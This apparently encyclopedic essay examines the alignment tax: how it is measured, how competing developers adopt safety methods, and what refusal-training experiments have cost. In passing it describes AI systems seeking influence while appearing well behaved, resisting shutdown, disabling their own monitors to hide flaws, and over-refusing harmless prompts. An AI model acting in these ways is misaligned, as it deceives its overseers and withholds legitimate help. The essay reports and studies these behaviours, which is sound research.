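# The alignment tax and the adoption of AI safety techniques across competing developers

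## The argument in a world of many AI developers

An alignment tax is the additional money, time or performance a developer gives up to build an AI system that does what its makers intend, instead of an equally capable one without that assurance. The idea matters most when several developers are building powerful AI at about the same time. Each decides separately whether to accept the tax, so a safety method protects the world only to the extent that developers use it. If that is right, getting developers to use good safety methods may be a larger part of the problem than inventing them.

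### Misalignment and safety techniques

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, distinguishes preventing crime from reducing reported crimes, which is much easier to measure. Suppose a city trains a system to direct its police and scores it on how few crimes are reported each month. Better patrols would improve the score, but so would making complaints hard to file or frightening the people who file them. A system that tries enough strategies will discover intimidation as well as patrols. The monthly figures would then look excellent for a while, even though the city never asked for intimidation.

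A safety technique is any method of training, testing, monitoring or restricting an AI system that lowers the chance of serious harm. The city could score its system on surveys of victims instead of on reports. It could also run the system in a simulation first and count the complaints that go missing, pay auditors to read the system's orders, or deny it access to the complaints database. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, surveys need interviewers, and a system that waits for an auditor acts late.

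The worry extends beyond local harms, such as misaligned police software in one city, to humans losing power worldwide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), describes an AI as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities or acquiring resources without permission. He uses "loss of control" to mean that this has gone so far, and people have failed so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs hold most of the power in the world and humans have lost theirs or died. The AIs would not have to plan this together, because different systems could escape control separately, for different ends, and keep fighting and trading with one another while people lost power. Carlsmith compares this with the rise of humans over other species, which no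 single group of humans organised. A balance of power among many AIs therefore would not by itself protect people.

### One leading project or many

How many developers need to use a safety technique depends partly on how quickly AI improves. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, defines takeoff speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful than today's and cause major changes in society. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, while a slow one lasts years. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff more precisely as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff by this definition means growth of about 19% a year over those four years, roughly six times the usual rate for the world economy.

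A separate question is whether one project, or one AI, gains enough power to control what everybody else does (a unipolar outcome) or nobody does (a multipolar outcome). The philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped much of this discussion in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before its rivals might have time to block them all and establish a "singleton", a single agent that governs the world. Bostrom called a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage and thought the frontrunner might gain one even if takeoff was not fast.

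In a unipolar world, alignment is mostly a problem for one developer. It may be enough for a working technique to exist and for the leader to use it, and a leader with no close rival can slow down to take more care. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a strategy of this sort, in which developers try to slow the race so that alignment research can catch up before anyone builds the decisive system. The essay attributes roughly this strategy to the leading Western laboratories and calls it highly risky. Its alternative is a fairly stable balance among many AIs that partly compete and partly cooperate.

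In a world of many developers, a developer's good practice covers only its own systems. If a laboratory finds a training method that reliably stops its models from seeking power, publishing the method does not by itself make its competitors' models any safer. Each competitor still has to read the paper, believe it, adapt the method to its own models and accept the alignment tax.

Bostrom discussed multipolar worlds briefly. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 17* (2015) summarises his definition, a situation in which no single agent takes over the world, and notes that people might deliberately bring one about for the sake of safety. Forecasting such a world also requires knowing how its agents interact. Bostrom applies this point to wages, capital and population growth. It holds for safety techniques too, because whether one developer uses them may depend on what the others do.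 Grace doubted that Bostrom's brief treatment reflected any consensus that multipolar outcomes were unlikely or unimportant.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating adoption as a problem of its own runs as follows.

1. Safety techniques cost something. A developer that uses them gets a weaker, dearer or later product than it could otherwise have had.
2. Competition discourages developers from paying, because a rival that skips the cost can use the savings to get ahead.
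3. Developers that do not adopt a technique can endanger everyone, including those who paid for it and people who never touched the unsafe system.
4. Techniques do not reach all developers by themselves.

Therefore adoption can be the bottleneck even after somebody has found a technique that works.

Cost and competition explain why a developer might know about a safety technique but not use it. When a technique spreads slowly or unevenly, other developers may be unable to use it because they lack the details, staff or computing power. The argument also depends on the claim that the danger is shared. If an unsafe system harmed only its owner and its customers, they would have good reason to pay for safety themselves, and outsiders would have little reason to get involved.

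Any of the premises might be false for a particular technique. Some safety methods may make the product better or cheaper, a negative alignment tax, and developers that hear of such a method will want it regardless of its safety benefits. A safeguard built into software everybody already used would spread with hardly anyone deciding to adopt it. The premises can also hold to different degrees. Developers might adopt a technique with a very small tax despite fierce competition, but could reject one with a large tax even in a fairly relaxed market. The size of the tax is therefore of little use in predicting adoption without knowing how much pressure developers are under.

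The conclusion also applies only once a working technique exists. If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, developers have nothing to adopt, however willing they are, and inventing a technique remains the bottleneck.

### Why a gradual takeoff makes adoption matter

The disagreement over whether AI progress would come from one project or many is older than the current AI industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued, against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies and building on each other's improvements.

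In a 2018 essay, Christiano defended a much quicker version of the gradual view. He argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. By the time someone built the better system, the world would be full of systems nearly as good. A common objection is that humans are not so different from chimpanzees but have vastly greater technological abilities, which looks like a sudden jump in evolution. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for that kind of ability, whereas AI developers try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage.

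A gradual takeoff does not guarantee a multipolar one. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) granted that the future might look like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but argued from historical analogies that a single project still had a 30% or greater chance of winning a decisive advantage. He later added that the argument "made a big mistake", so the figure deserves little weight. The problem he raised remains, though, because when progress speeds up, a three-month lead may contain what used to be years of progress, and rivals only months behind could be far less capable.

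In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described what might go wrong if AI spreads widely before anyone notices a crisis. His account has two parts. In the gradual part, which he called "going out with a whimper", trial and error gets very good at reaching goals that people can measure, and human judgement about goals they cannot measure loses influence. Companies profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police systems create a false sense of security, and legislation only appears to address real problems. People notice some of this and correct the measures, but correcting them eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning and passes to machines that are themselves optimised for measurable targets. Because people do get richer for a while, there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

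The other part is more abrupt. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence, for almost any purpose, has a reason to score well because good performance brings it more influence. Tests for good behaviour then also favour systems that are skilled at appearing well behaved. Early failures might be limited, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People would understand the danger in general terms but be unable to measure it, and precautions might be expensive. Later, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off cascading failures among automated systems that society had come to depend on, and people would be unable to regain control. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he thought any precise version of the catastrophe was very unlikely.

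This scenario is relevant to adoption because many different owners run the AI systems in it, so one careful company or police force changes little. Christiano wrote that states that slowed down sharply would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", which applies the premise about competition to countries. His scenario gives less support to the strongest reading of the premise about shared danger. Because things go wrong nearly everywhere in it, it shows why widespread neglect would be dangerous but leaves open whether one or two careless developers could do comparable damage in an otherwise careful world.

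### Competitiveness as part of the solution

Carlsmith made the link between safety and competition explicit in his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024), which break an AI safety goal into six components: what the system can do, what it must not do, which tasks people can get it to perform, how competitive the techniques for building it are, how confident its builders want to be of achieving all this, and whether the techniques would work on more capable models. Carlsmith requires a safe method to keep up with its rivals well enough that nobody else's less carefully built AI takes over. A technique that works perfectly on its inventor's models can therefore still fail to meet this requirement.

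How competitive a safety technique has to be depends on who else is in the race. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes "fully competitive safety", which would let a developer keep pace with even extremely incautious rivals all the way to the most powerful AI possible, from "adequately competitive safety", which requires only that the alignment tax be low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control. He thinks adequately competitive safety is enough. One example in the notes of a trade-off people might accept is safe AIs that run 10% slower. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could probably accept that slowdown, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind might lose its lead.

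Carlsmith also lists ways the world could still lose control of AI even if one actor solved the problem for its own systems. A rogue AI might already be loose. The careful developer might hold too small a share of overall power relative to less cautious ones, or its solution might not keep up in an ongoing race. He does not think these outcomes are inevitable. Nearly every actor has a basic interest in not losing control of its AI, so better information about the risks could make careless developers more careful, and sharing techniques could make it easier for them to be careful. A developer with safe superintelligent help could also use it to address the dangers its rivals were creating. But he finds some ways of stabilising the situation, such as large amounts of top-down control, frightening in themselves.

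### The frontier developers in late 2026

A frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable in the world. In late 2026, the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 17, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a combined measure of ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Rankings change quickly. Three weeks earlier, Google's best model scored 50, eight points below the top model (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

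Meta also belongs on the list, at least for some kinds of work. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a September test of coding agents, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra and two of Anthropic's models, a few points behind the leader. The strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), DeepSeek, and Z.ai (which makes GLM). They lead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These models trail the best closed models by some months.

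Which company comes first depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that on the research group Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Anthropic's model led on software engineering, 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work but still judges it bad at software engineering.

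These results show a multipolar field, in which several companies in two countries build models of similar ability and none has a lead that would let it stop the others. They don't establish whether the takeoff itself will be multipolar. The tests cover only models that developers have released or announced, so they would miss a larger lead inside a laboratory, and a company whose AI began to speed up its own research might pull away. For now, if only the top-ranked developer used a safety technique, several models of nearly equal ability would lack it.

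## What an alignment tax is and how to measure it

Whether developers adopt a safety technique depends partly on what they give up to use it, which researchers call the "alignment tax" but measure in different ways. Some count lost test scores and others count months of delay, so a technique can appear to have no tax by one measure and a large tax by another.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two imaginary projects to build a very advanced AI, with access to the same ideas and similar computing power. One project hurried where it could but stayed careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. The other cut every possible corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer, or at least two years longer if the careless project would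 take more than four years.

Yudkowsky's reasons came from ordinary engineering. A careful team writes extra code for monitoring, tests more, restricts itself to designs it can inspect and stops work when something unexpected happens. He compared this with launching a space probe, which needs unusually thorough checking because nobody can correct the probe afterwards. Such analogies make a delay plausible, but they don't establish whether it would be 10%, 50% or 500%.

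Christiano used the word "tax" in a 2019 talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global. Wiktionary lists the talk as the earliest recorded use of *alignment tax* and notes that Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano wanted an AI that was both competent and robustly trying to do what he wanted. Where the two aims conflict, the tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

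Christiano used alignment in a narrow sense that leaves out honest mistakes, so an assistant that misunderstands a request may still be aligned. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape*, pointed out that the tax applies only to alignment, not competence. Making an AI more competent also costs money, but developers would spend that money anyway.

The reference page on the alignment tax on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes two extremes. At one, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other, aligning it eliminates all of its performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and no system. According to the page, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

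For taxes between these extremes, Christiano described two responses. People can try to get developers to accept the tax, which according to the EA Forum's entry on the term could mean persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. They can also try to reduce the tax by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. For example, someone who thinks an AI with readable beliefs would be easier to align than an opaque neural network might try to make the readable kind more capable.

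Researchers disagree about how low the tax has to go. AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano* contrasts him with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Christiano cared more about making aligned AI that could compete with unaligned AI, while the institute's researchers were more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities. Limiting an AI to a few tasks sacrifices most of its potential performance, so their approach depends much more on someone being willing to accept that loss.

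### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who then led safety research at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and wages for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to release.

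Each kind of alignment tax discourages adoption even without competitors. Customers pay less for a weaker product, high development costs deter investors, and every day of delay loses sales to people who would have bought the unaligned version.

Leike's main example was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions. The team collected prompts and example answers, then trained the model on those answers. Next, it collected people's comparisons between the model's own attempts, trained a second model to predict these preferences, trained the main model against those predictions, and tested the result on people. Most steps needed several attempts. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but later only about three, because the team could reuse much of the data and code.

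Developers can often exchange one kind of tax for another. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data into the alignment training. This reduced the performance tax but raised the development tax, because training on the added data uses more computing power. A study that reported only test scores would have left out that increase.

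Complexity can also discourage developers from using a technique. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures what it calls the safety tax by lost ability and difficulty of implementation, and argues that developers are more likely to use techniques with a low tax. Its own method adds synthetic text to a model's original training data. This requires no new algorithm or kind of model, so the method is easier to fit into an existing training process.

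### Measuring lost performance

Most experiments measure only the performance tax, because test scores are easy to collect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the standard formula:

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

If a model scores 80 before alignment and 77 afterwards, the tax is three points. If it scores 82 afterwards, the tax is minus two, so alignment has made the model better at the test. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use almost the same formula for reasoning ability but replace any negative result with zero, so their tax can't be negative.

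Whether gains offset losses can change the measured tax considerably. Suppose alignment lowers a model's mathematics score by six points and raises its instruction-following score by four. The average tax across the two scores is one point if the gain offsets the loss, but three points if the researcher counts the gain as zero.

*SAVeR²* also gives a mathematical account of how the loss can arise. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that improves some score. A step that improves safety may damage reasoning if the two scores call for different changes. For a single step, the extra loss of reasoning ability is approximately:

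tax per step ≈ −(step size) × (safety direction · reasoning direction)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. The tax has the opposite sign, and a negative tax would count as zero under the paper's overall definition.

Both papers try to reduce the tax by removing from each safety step the part that would disturb general ability. The approximation is reliable only for small steps, and the method protects only the abilities that the developer checks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that conflicting directions explain only part of the tax. Other causes include the choice of training data and badly calibrated refusals.

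Leike preferred to measure the tax as the extra computing power needed to recover the lost performance. Suppose an unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs worse. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power at the time of use to reach Z, the tax is T%.

One way to use extra computing power is to have the model write several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model must always write two answers to match one from the unaligned model, it uses twice as much computing power, and the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, the model has to write four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the other 90%. Its average use is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original, so the tax is 30%. Leike originally got 40% because he multiplied four by 10% and left out the other tasks, a mistake that a commenter spotted.

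This measure is easy to convert into money. At a 30% tax, a company that would have spent $100 million running the unaligned model would spend $130 million on the aligned one, whereas a three-point drop on a test has no obvious price. However, the measure works only when extra computing power can restore the lost performance. A model that refuses a reasonable request may refuse it on all four attempts. Somebody, or another program, also has to pick the best of the four answers, and Leike's calculation leaves out the cost of doing so.

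Neither measure records how much safer the alignment work makes the model. A developer that makes no attempt to align its model incurs no tax, and one that makes only superficial changes may incur very little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test AI safety, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and fit with people's preferences together. It also discusses the hypothesis that some alignment training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning, and finds evidence compatible with this in some models, but not enough for a general rule. Where the hypothesis is true, a low tax may partly mean that training changed little of the model's underlying knowledge and reasoning.

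### Choosing the unaligned baseline

An alignment tax is the difference between an aligned system and an unaligned one, so its size depends on which unaligned system a researcher chooses. The pretrained model is the obvious choice, but hardly anyone could use it as a product, because it has learned to continue text rather than to help and may answer a question with more questions. According to Leike, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. By that comparison, alignment training had an enormously negative tax.

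This comparison is a poor guide to whether a developer would skip safety work, because a developer that skipped it would still teach its model to follow instructions. A more realistic baseline is a model with all the training that makes it helpful and none of the training that makes it safe. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay about whether safety can improve products, imagined telling human raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, and expected the model's capabilities to improve, if anything. Against this baseline, the safety component of training could impose a small tax even if customers love the training as a whole.

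Published studies use different baselines. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) reserves "alignment tax" for what a pretrained model forgets during its first round of alignment. Later rounds start from a model that already follows instructions and involve a different trade-off, between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use the pretrained model as the baseline in their formula, but their experiments start from models that already follow instructions, so their figures are probably more relevant to a company with a working product than the formula suggests.

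Some techniques make the comparison easy. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Amanda Askell and colleagues (2021) used a written prompt to ask a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tested the same model with and without the prompt. The tax was small, but on Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, formatting changed the scores much more than the prompt did. A tax of a point or two may therefore be smaller than the effect of how a researcher formats the questions.

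### Refusals and misuse

Standard tests also miss some drawbacks that customers notice immediately. A model that lectures a novelist who asks for help with a murder scene is a worse product, even if its mathematics score is unchanged. Leike counted such refusals as a performance tax. His example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released with fairly strict safeguards, which made some legitimate uses harder. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and spread more widely, but they differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not explain why.

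It is doubtful whether these restrictions are about alignment. If a model gives accurate instructions for making a weapon because a user asked for them, it is doing what the user wants, and the danger comes from the user. A filter that blocks the answer protects the public without changing what the model is trying to do. In Christiano's narrow sense, the cost of the filter comes from preventing misuse and is not an alignment tax.

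Researchers often use one name for both taxes. LessWrong's page treats "safety tax" as a synonym for "alignment tax", while *SAVeR²* uses "safety tax" for the reasoning ability a model loses when it learns to recognise and refuse malicious requests. Both taxes can discourage a developer, but the tax from teaching a model to refuse weapons questions is poor evidence about the tax from stopping a much more capable model from seeking power.

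### Costs that change over time

If a laboratory spends $20 million inventing a safety training method and then publishes it, a rival still needs engineers and computing power to apply the method but doesn't have to repeat the research. The inventor's total spending would therefore overstate the tax on other developers. Leike made a similar distinction between the work needed to align current models and the search for a method that would work on AI of any ability. The search would be a one-time cost, which he thought should not count towards the cost of aligning today's products.

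The tax can also rise. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats it as varying with how powerful a technology is. Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, after engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings too. Others, such as computer security, are "ongoing", because each advance in computing gives attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort at the start and a smaller one indefinitely.

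In Cotton-Barratt's model, the tax at a given level of capability is the total investment in safety needed by that point, divided by the total investment in capability. For example, if developers have spent $1 billion on capability and need to have spent $50 million on safety, the tax is 5%. If they need to have spent $20 billion on safety by the time they have spent $100 billion on capability, the tax will have risen to 20%, and developers used to spending 5% will have invested far too little in safety. The safety investment needed also depends on how much risk developers will tolerate, so the curve relating the tax to capability is different for each level of risk.

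Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems have fewer ways to cause a global catastrophe, and by the time much stronger systems exist, researchers may have good general methods and AI help in applying them. In between, AI might speed up capability research much more than safety research. He is not very confident about any of this, but the general point about a rising tax does not depend on his guess. Leike expected existing techniques to stop working once AI did tasks that people could not easily evaluate, because the techniques rely on people judging the results. If he is right, a low tax on present models is a poor guide to the tax on later ones.

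### Negative taxes and windfalls

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the best possible tax is negative, not zero. The essay's main example is GPT-4, which became more useful and better aligned after its developers trained it on human feedback.

An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to increase its profits within the next 3 to 12 months. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, is one proposed example. Its software divides a research question into small steps that people can check. Elicit's customers need accurate answers and will pay for them, so a more transparent system is also a better product. A windfall differs from a negative performance tax, which is a gain in ability rather than profit. A technique could slow a model down slightly and still be a windfall if customers valued its reliability enough.

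One of several objections from commenters on the essay was that "useful" and "aligned" overlap in the GPT-4 example, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. Another concerned what else a developer could do with its money. Suppose that $10 million of alignment work would raise a model's score by two points, but the same amount of ordinary research would raise it by five. The formula gives a tax of minus two, but the developer gives up three points by choosing alignment work. A company in a close race may care more about those three points than about the negative tax.

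A third commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from how much harder it is to build a safe version of world-changing AI than a dangerous one. Alignment work could make every current product more useful even if the safe version remained far harder to build. Negative taxes on chatbots are therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's prediction about much more advanced systems.

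Customers may also get a real improvement while a hidden problem remains, because people who rate a model's answers can penalise only the faults they recognise. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which an AI sometimes hides flaws in its work by disabling the systems that monitor it. Its developers catch some of these cases and train against them. As with Christiano's influence-seeking systems, the AI gets better at appearing well behaved while its aims stay the same. The scenario is hypothetical and does not show how often training has this effect. But if it happened, customers would see a more reliable product, and the company would record a negative tax.

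Safety gains that require no extra safety work may also be less dependable than they first appear. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines monitorability, meaning how much a model's written reasoning reveals about how it reaches its answers. Training on problems with checkable answers can improve monitorability without any extra safety work, but more capable models were not reliably easier to monitor. In one small model, mathematical ability and monitorability rose together, while in another they moved in opposite directions, so a developer that wanted readable reasoning would still have to test for it.

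### AI that does alignment research

How large a tax is acceptable depends on what the AI is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much for a company that sells access to a model, because its customers can easily switch to a rival. An AI used for alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers, so its developer can accept a need for far more computing power than an unaligned AI would use, as long as it can afford the total.

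In Leike's example, alignment research would cost 1% of a new AI system's development budget if an untaxed AI did the work. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that cost, bringing the total to 11% of the budget. He suggested that a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some circumstances. But a hundredfold tax would need a smaller starting cost, because in this example it would raise the research cost to 101% of the budget, roughly doubling the cost of the new system.

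The calculation changes if researchers need to find a lasting solution only once, because the outcome then depends on whether people can raise enough money to pay for the discovery before it is too late. A higher tax wastes money, but it changes the outcome only if the cost is already close to the most they can raise in time.

Leike attached two conditions to this argument. If every new generation of AI needs its own alignment work, the tax must not rise much from one generation to the next, or it will compound. The work must also finish in time. A developer might use untaxed AI to improve capabilities while its alignment researchers use AI that needs ten times as much computing power for the same result. Unless the developer gave them a correspondingly larger share of its computing power, alignment could fall behind. People would then have to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike considered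 a very difficult coordination problem.

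## What safety techniques have cost so far

Researchers can test whether safety techniques make a model less capable by running the same benchmarks before and after safety training. Most who have done this used small open-weight models and trained them to refuse harmful requests. In these experiments, scores on reasoning tests fell by anywhere from about two-thirds to no measurable amount, depending largely on how the models were trained. There is much less evidence about how stopping a model from pursuing hidden aims affects its performance.

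### Early losses and repairs

InstructGPT (2022) was an early example of the tax. People preferred its answers, but its scores fell on some standard tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later experiments in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training worked best as a remedy. Like the other remedies in the survey, it reduced the loss but left a slight one.

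### Refusal training in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training a model to do this can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so its developer may have to train it to refuse again. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) measured how much this extra training reduces a model's performance.

The experiment began with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen model that other researchers had trained on worked solutions. That training had raised the model's average score on three math and science tests from 41% to 63%, but the share of harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer had also risen, from 17% to 60%.

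Huang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 safety examples from one of two collections. DirectRefusal, which they put together, pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a refusal. SafeChain examples contain a long chain of reasoning before the answer. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to under 1%, but it cut the reasoning average to 32%, lower than before the model had learnt to reason. SafeChain left the average at 56%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions.

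The team repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models that started from the same Qwen model. The table gives their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and their rates of harmful answers, all in percent.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
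| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal was effective on all three models but greatly reduced their performance. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's performance by only one point but did little for its safety, and it lowered LIMO's by eight points without making it any safer. Safety training for s1.1-32B on eight high-end chips took only ten minutes with DirectRefusal and about fifteen with SafeChain, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

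A commercial developer could probably do better. The team trained the models on safety examples alone, without mixing in reasoning problems to maintain their skills, and described the procedure as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. The team also defined harm broadly enough that one of its examples of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word.

Other evidence suggests that a model can be good at both reasoning and refusing. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from the Chinese company Huawei, compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three that best resisted attempts to get harmful answers out of them were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. The comparison doesn't show what their developers gave up to make them safe.

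Chance could explain an alignment tax of one or two points, but it can't plausibly explain the 31-point fall in the average after DirectRefusal. AIME 2024, one of the three tests Huang and colleagues used, is a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, so the ten-point drop after SafeChain came from three answers. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

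### Methods that shrink the tax

Several methods published in 2026 recover much of the lost ability, though usually with some other drawback. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. Safety examples usually contain reasoning written by a person or a different model, so the training may change how the model reasons as well as what it refuses. They therefore have the model rewrite each example in its own words before training, and they keep the original if the rewrite rambles or comments on the instructions.

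They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the earlier study. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples lowered it to 48.7%. The safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting the examples therefore prevented most of the reasoning loss, but left the safety score about three points lower than the original examples did.

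A loss of nine points would still matter to a company in a close race, and the model's reasoning score fell further, by 13.7 and 15.5 points, after training on rewritten versions of two other collections of safety examples. Xie and colleagues found that the loss grew as the training text became less like the model's own, which supports their explanation, but rewriting doesn't remove every cause of the loss.

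Sun, Zhang and colleagues changed the training steps rather than the examples, removing from each step the part that would damage general ability. They tested this projection on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 safety examples. Without the projection, training in two stages raised Qwen's score for resisting harmful requests from 45 to 96 but lowered its score for following precise instructions from 64 to 52. With it, Qwen scored 97 for resisting harmful requests and stayed at 64 for following instructions. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell from 73.5 to 70.6 with the projection, slightly lower than the 72.1 it scored after ordinary training.

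The projection reduces the loss of performance but also slows training down, because the computer must repeatedly calculate which directions to avoid. It lengthened one stage of ordinary safety training by about 60%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general training data instead, a remedy similar to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, brought the time to 4 hours 5 minutes.

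The study's headline figure makes the benefit of the projection look larger than it is. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report an "average gain" for Qwen of 34% without the projection and 43% with it. They average percentage changes on ten tests of safety and ability, so a tiny improvement on a test with very low scores can raise the average a lot. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of correct answers was 0.5% without the projection and 3% with it. That difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that the projection adds to the average. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual scores.

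*SAVeR²* comes closer to removing the loss of reasoning ability. Sun, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for recognising malicious requests, keeping harmful details out of their reasoning and giving answers that matched their analysis. They trained the models on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time and used a similar projection. Across three DeepSeek reasoning models, average safety scores rose from 31% to 83% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 44% to 93% at 7 billion and from 66% to 94% at 14 billion. Average scores for mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by less than 1.5 points.

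The 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell by less than a point, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Its scores on the other four tests stayed the same or rose slightly. A company selling a coding assistant would care much more about the programming score than the average.

The larger drawback was false refusals. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave the models harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of them before the safety training and 48% after it. The team then added harmless examples to the training and rewarded the model for answering them, which reduced false refusals to 22% but lowered the safety score from 99% to 96%. Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals than this, because most of what they ask doesn't look suspicious. But a measure of the alignment tax that counted only reasoning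 would have left out false refusals.

### Whether the results apply to larger models

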